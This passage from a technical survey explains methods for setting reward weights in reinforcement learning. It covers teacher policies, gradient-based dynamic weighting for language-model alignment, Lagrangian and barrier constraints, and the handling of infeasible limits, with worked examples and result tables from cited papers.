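4. The teacher receives the student's main reward as its own and updates its policy.

The researchers tested the method on a robot in narrow corridors and on a small off-road vehicle. During training, the vehicle's weight for progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, while its weights for speed and for not stalling rose from 0.52 to 0.65. The weight for the tilting penalty rose and then fell again.

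| Success rate | Teacher | Expert-designed weights | Random weights | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, simulated | 82.7% | 80.3% | 76.2% | 71.0% |
| Off-road, simulated | 76.7% | 34.4% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| Off-road, physical | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Not reported |

The gain in the corridors is small, little more than one standard deviation of either result. The off-road gain is large, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure of only about 20% for the expert-designed rewards. The physical trials also favour the teacher's policy, but there were only ten. If the teacher's policy and the expert-designed one were equally reliable, the seven successes would still split five to two in the teacher's favour about one time in 12.

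Wang and colleagues did not train a student with the teacher's average weights held fixed, so some of the gain may come from better weights rather than from changing them during training. People also still set the scale of the rewards by hand. In off-road driving, the teacher's weights multiply fixed amounts of 5 for progress and 0.5 for excessive tilting, so the tilting penalty can never exceed 0.5, however often the vehicle rolls over.

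A language model can also adjust the relative weights of reward terms. In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it does so after reading training diagnostics, while the definitions of each stage and of success stay fixed. The resulting controllers succeeded in 82% of attempts across nine robot-arm tasks. The weights alone can't explain this result, because the success rate was zero with the same reward terms but no starting policy learned from demonstrations. Without that policy, the arm often satisfied the orientation terms while moving away from its target.

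### Shifting weight to objectives that can still improve

In language-model training, some objectives are much quicker to learn than others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each objective i and then update the weights:

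Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ × e^(ηIᵢ/μ), then divide all weights by their sum

An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, meaning it can still improve quickly, or if improving it also helps the others. The step size η and the damping factor μ control how fast the weights change.

Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 0.5) for brevity. They add up to (3, 0.5), so the three values of I are 6, 3 and 0.25. With equal starting weights and η/μ = 0.1, one update gives weights of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.24. In the real training run, the weight on brevity also fell, soon reaching about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy.

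The table compares adaptive weights with fixed, equal weights for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each number is an average over the best trade-offs the model reached during training.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| | Adaptive | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 76.0% | 1336 | 85.0% |
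| | Adaptive | 80.2% | 1202 | 86.8% |
| RLOO | Equal | 82.0% | 847 | 93.7% |
| | Adaptive | 82.0% | 701 | 98.0% |

Another experiment in the same paper weakens the case for adaptive weights, which look clearly better here. With GRPO and a constant learning rate, fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the others reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0% clarity, almost exactly the adaptive result. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the adaptation.

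The rule also doesn't account for how important each objective is. If brevity is replaced with a safety objective that conflicts with the other two and has the gradient (−0.5, 0.1), the safety objective's value of I is −1.24, and one update cuts its weight from 0.33 to 0.23. An objective that is too hard for the model also loses weight. If every answer fails, the reward never varies, the gradient is zero, and the weight gradually shifts to whatever the model can already learn. Lu and colleagues saw limited gains on two models whose shorter answers were less accurate.

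### Stating a limit instead of a weight

A designer who can't say what a fall should cost may still know how many falls are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from that number. The agent maximizes its expected return J_R on the condition that

J_C ≤ d

where J_C is the measured cost, such as the share of runs in which the robot falls, and d is the limit. The usual method combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

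L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight, and the algorithm sets it. The policy trains on the ordinary reward minus λ times the cost. Every so often, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

Suppose the robot may fall in at most 5% of runs, λ starts at 0 and η is 10.

| Update | Measured falls | Excess over the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
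|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.20 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.07 | +0.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3% | −0.02 | −0.2 | 2.5 |

The multiplier λ stops changing when the robot falls in exactly 5% of runs, or when it reaches zero because the robot stays within the limit without a penalty. Its final value is the weight on falls, relative to the task reward, that the designer would otherwise have had to guess. If the designer doubles the task reward, λ must also double to enforce the same limit, and the update makes that adjustment automatically.

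If the step size η is too large, λ can overshoot. With η = 100, the first update would raise λ to 20, and the robot might stop walking. It would then never fall, but λ would shrink by only 5 per update. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes overshooting and oscillation as the usual weakness of the method. The convergence proof in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) requires λ to change much more slowly than the policy, and assumes that the agent can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

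Rare events are harder still. If the limit is one crash in 100,000 trips and each batch has 1,000 trips, a car exactly at the limit has no crash in 99% of batches, and λ falls slightly after each of those. When a batch does have one crash, its measured rate is 100 times the limit. The errors average out, but only over a very large number of trips.

### Learned penalties against fixed ones

Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor force of six simulated robots to 25% and compared their learned penalty with fixed ones. Each cell gives the force followed by the reward.

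| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313 | 16.6%, 1012 | 15.2%, 1032 |

The fixed weight of 0.1 was too small for the humanoid to meet the limit, but so large for the half-cheetah that it earned no reward. The learned weight kept every robot below the limit or within two percentage points of it. However, it cut the walker's reward by 82%, even though the walker had met the limit with no penalty. A learned weight that rises early in training can evidently do lasting damage even if the agent turns out not to need the penalty.

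Limits help most when there are several requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off lava 99% of the time. They first tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, and only two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. When they added a third requirement, about energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

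They then stated the requirements as limits. Each cost is 1 when the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rate of that behaviour, and the designer can set a limit of 1% without knowing the scale of the reward. The agent met each requirement when trained with that one alone. With five at once, it met all of them but failed the task entirely, because it had found a harmless routine that it couldn't leave without breaking a limit. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs. Learning was fastest when the multiplier for that requirement also scaled the ordinary task reward, which guides the agent before its first success.

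### Walking robots and language models

Designers of walking robots often tune ten or more reward terms. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that this often takes months. They kept three terms, for following commands, using less motor force and moving smoothly, and replaced the rest with limits. The limits on joint angles, speeds and forces can come from the robot's description file. Others are in ordinary units, such as a minimum foot height of 0.1 metres. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, adjusting only one reward weight from robot to robot.

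Their algorithm uses a barrier instead of a multiplier. It adds log(d − J_C) ÷ t to the objective for each limit, and this term plunges as the cost approaches d. The setting t controls how steep the plunge is. Because the logarithm doesn't exist beyond the limit, the method has to loosen the limit for beginners:

current limit = max(d, J_C + α × d)

If the target is 5%, the robot is at 40% and α is 0.1, the current limit is 40.5%, and it tightens as the robot improves. Without this kind of allowance, the beginner's problem returns. *CaT* (2024), which gives violations a chance of ending the run, found that learning failed completely when the limits were too strict from the start.

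Researchers training language models had already limited individual reward components or maximized helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. Normalizing each reward and penalty separately matters here too, because otherwise raising one multiplier changes the effect of all the others. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, policies trained with separate normalization kept to the limits better and did at least as well on the task. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization no longer optimizes exactly the original Lagrangian.

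### What the designer still has to set

None of these methods removes hand-tuning. They change which numbers a person has to choose.

| Method | The algorithm finds | The designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rewards | When to introduce behaviour terms | Final weight, length of the transition, which terms count as task |
| Reward Training Wheels | Auxiliary weights at each point in training | Main reward, largest size of each term, the teacher's settings |
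| Gradient-based weights | Relative weights | Starting weights, step size, damping |
| Multipliers | Penalty weights | Limits, step size, starting values |
| Barriers | How strongly to enforce each limit | Limits, steepness, loosening, remaining reward weights |

A limit is easier to choose than a weight when it comes from outside the learning problem, as a motor's rated force or a legal accident rate does. The designer can also check whether the trained agent meets the limit by counting violations. Step sizes and transition lengths don't correspond to anything outside the learning problem, but one setting may work for many tasks. Freitag and colleagues used the same staging settings in all their main experiments.

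Energy use and smoothness have no natural threshold, as Freitag and colleagues point out, so a designer would have to try out limits just as with weights. This is probably why Kim and colleagues kept exactly these two as weighted rewards. A limit also gives the agent no reason to do better than it requires. A robot allowed to fall in 5% of runs will fall that often if risky steps save time, and all the falls could happen on stairs. An agent can also meet a limit on an average by alternating between extremes, which is one reason a weighted sum can miss a balanced policy.

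Limits are little help in setting the intermediate rewards in Door-Key. A requirement to unlock the door in 99% of runs gives an untrained agent no more guidance than a reward for unlocking it, and the designer still has to decide how much reward the agent should get for picking up the key.

### When the limits can't all be met

If no policy satisfies a limit, its multiplier never stops growing. Roy and colleagues showed this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The penalty swamped everything else, the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling all the weights, including the one on the task, to add up to 1:

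λₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ (sum of e^z over the task and all the limits)

The algorithm now adjusts the underlying scores z. Training stayed stable, and the agent recovered when the researchers replaced the impossible limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. But an impossible limit can still take almost all the weight. If its score reaches 5 while the scores for the task and one other limit stay at 0, it gets 98.7% of the total weight and the task gets 0.7%.

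Another option is to soften such a limit. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) adjusts the multiplier's step size during training, which, according to Roy and colleagues, softens limits that the agent still can't satisfy after a given time. The algorithm may then sacrifice the requirement that is hardest to learn, even if it matters most. A designer can make that choice instead by watching the multipliers, because a multiplier that keeps rising shows which limit the agent isn't meeting. It doesn't show whether the limit is impossible to meet or the agent just needs more training.
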